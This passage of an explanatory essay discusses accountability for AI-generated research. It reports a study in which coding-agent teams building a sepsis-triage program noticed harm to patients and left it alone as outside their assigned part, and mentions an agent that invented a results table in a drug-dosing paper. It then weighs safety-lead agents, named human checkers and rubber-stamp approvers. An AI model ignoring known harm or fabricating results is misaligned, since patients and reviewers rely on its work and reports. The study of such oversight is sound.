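In one task, AI agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents built on the same model.

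The team's program often missed many more sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only about 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

Averaged over the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to about 4 points. Some agents saw the harm but left it alone because it lay outside the part of the program they had to write.

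Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. Neither did having the agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, though it worked unevenly on two of the models. Combining a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements was the most reliable remedy and raised the share by 32 points.

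This closely resembles the volunteer's dilemma, but the cause must be different because the agents faced no penalty and had no spare time to protect. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that each agent keeps to its own part because developers train agents to follow their instructions closely. The evidence has limits. All five models came from Anthropic. Another language model assessed the agents' behaviour from their transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its assessment. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

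Still, the result gives developers something to try. The agent that wrote the dosing paper could have included a safety lead, a component dedicated to tracing every reported number to a file, with the power to stop the manuscript. That might well have caught the invented table, but it would not have made anyone accountable, because the safety lead would itself be software.

### Assigning each check to a person

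The most direct way to avoid the volunteer's dilemma is to name the person who must verify each AI contribution, as *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* recommends. To keep the work manageable, the paper also proposes three levels of checking. Software would check everything, people would inspect random samples and whatever the software flagged, and only high-stakes claims would get a full human review. A paper on drug doses would clearly need the full review.

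*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) suggests that institutions identify the judgments that need an owner, meaning someone who can explain the reasoning, endorse the conclusion, respond to a challenge and correct a mistake. Three such judgments would have covered the dosing paper's main faults: that code produced the main table, that the headline figure fairly represents all the runs, and that the method is either new or properly credited. The postdoc could have owned the first and the principal investigator the second, while a colleague who knew the literature could have owned the third.

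Ye adds that a record of what the AI did cannot show whether anyone has adopted its conclusions as their own. Identifiers for AI systems have a similar limit. *AICID* (2026) proposes giving every AI author a standard identifier linked to the human operator who deployed it. An editor could then find the postdoc quickly, but would still not know whether the postdoc had checked anything.

Dividing the work this way can leave gaps between the parts. Levy sets out options without choosing among them, and under one, authors would answer only for their own contributions. That is fair to a specialist who cannot judge the rest. But the sepsis teams went wrong partly because agents kept to their own parts and nobody tested the whole. The colleague responsible for the method might have assumed the table was sound, and the postdoc might have assumed the method was new. Someone also has to check the paper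 as a whole, which is a good job for a guarantor.

A guarantor who only signs a form would add little, so a journal could require the guarantor to open the run log and answer two or three questions that the manuscript leaves unanswered, such as how many runs the agent made and which file contains the values in the main table. For the dosing paper, the truthful answers would have been that the agent made 20 runs and that no file contains the values. The guarantor could use an AI checker to find the answers, because the aim is to discover that the file is missing, not to prove that someone read every line. A dishonest guarantor could still make up a file name, but an editor who asked for the file would find out.

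King proposes a laboratory-level responsibility map that specifies who approves the work, who verifies it and who reports incidents. King also wants institutions to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. A map would help most with the other 29 manuscripts, since it could establish in advance who must examine them if one turns out to contain invented results.

People who object also need protection. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which concerns decisions about the most advanced AI systems, proposes recording in writing, before anyone acts, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. An outside supervisor would see the challengers' names but the public would not, so that junior staff could object without suffering for it. A laboratory could keep a similar record, so that a doctoral student who doubted the dosing table might tell someone outside the laboratory without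 having to accuse its head.

Deciding who should oversee the arrangement itself is harder. Thompson wants organisations to appoint overseers who must find and correct faults in how the organisation works, and who take the blame if they fail. Overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, but these requirements can conflict because people usually learn how an organisation works from colleagues they come to depend on. The postdoc knew most about the agent but badly wanted the papers published. A university integrity officer would be more independent. The officer might know nothing about drug doses, but could still notice that a laboratory had started producing ten manuscripts a month and ask who was checking them.

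### An approver without time to check

Any of these proposals can become a formality in which someone signs without checking the work. King warns that placing a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create the illusion of accountability. The approver needs enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene. Stanford Law School gives the example of the health insurer Cigna, which reportedly used a system that let its doctors reject claims in batches after an average of 1.2 seconds on each, though a doctor was formally responsible for every rejection.

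*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who approves 300 of an agent's proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The book calls such a reviewer a moral crumple zone and argues that approval does not transfer responsibility away from the organisation that runs the agent. It also notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent works for (its principal) and the person who reviews its output. A university that hired someone to approve agents' papers could not safely assume it had passed on the liability.

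Checkers should still be named despite this warning, but they need to be given what the job requires. If no one is named, the authors face the volunteer's dilemma again. But a person named on too many papers ends up like the reviewer with 96 seconds. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that more AI-generated research will need more human experts to review it, and calls meaningful review of every case a key design challenge.

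If the principal investigator had been the named checker for all 30 manuscripts, at 15 hours each, the checks would have taken 450 hours, or more than 11 weeks of full-time work in a period of about 13 weeks. At five hours a week, the principal investigator would have had time to check four, and the laboratory would have had to hold back the other 26 or find more people to check them.
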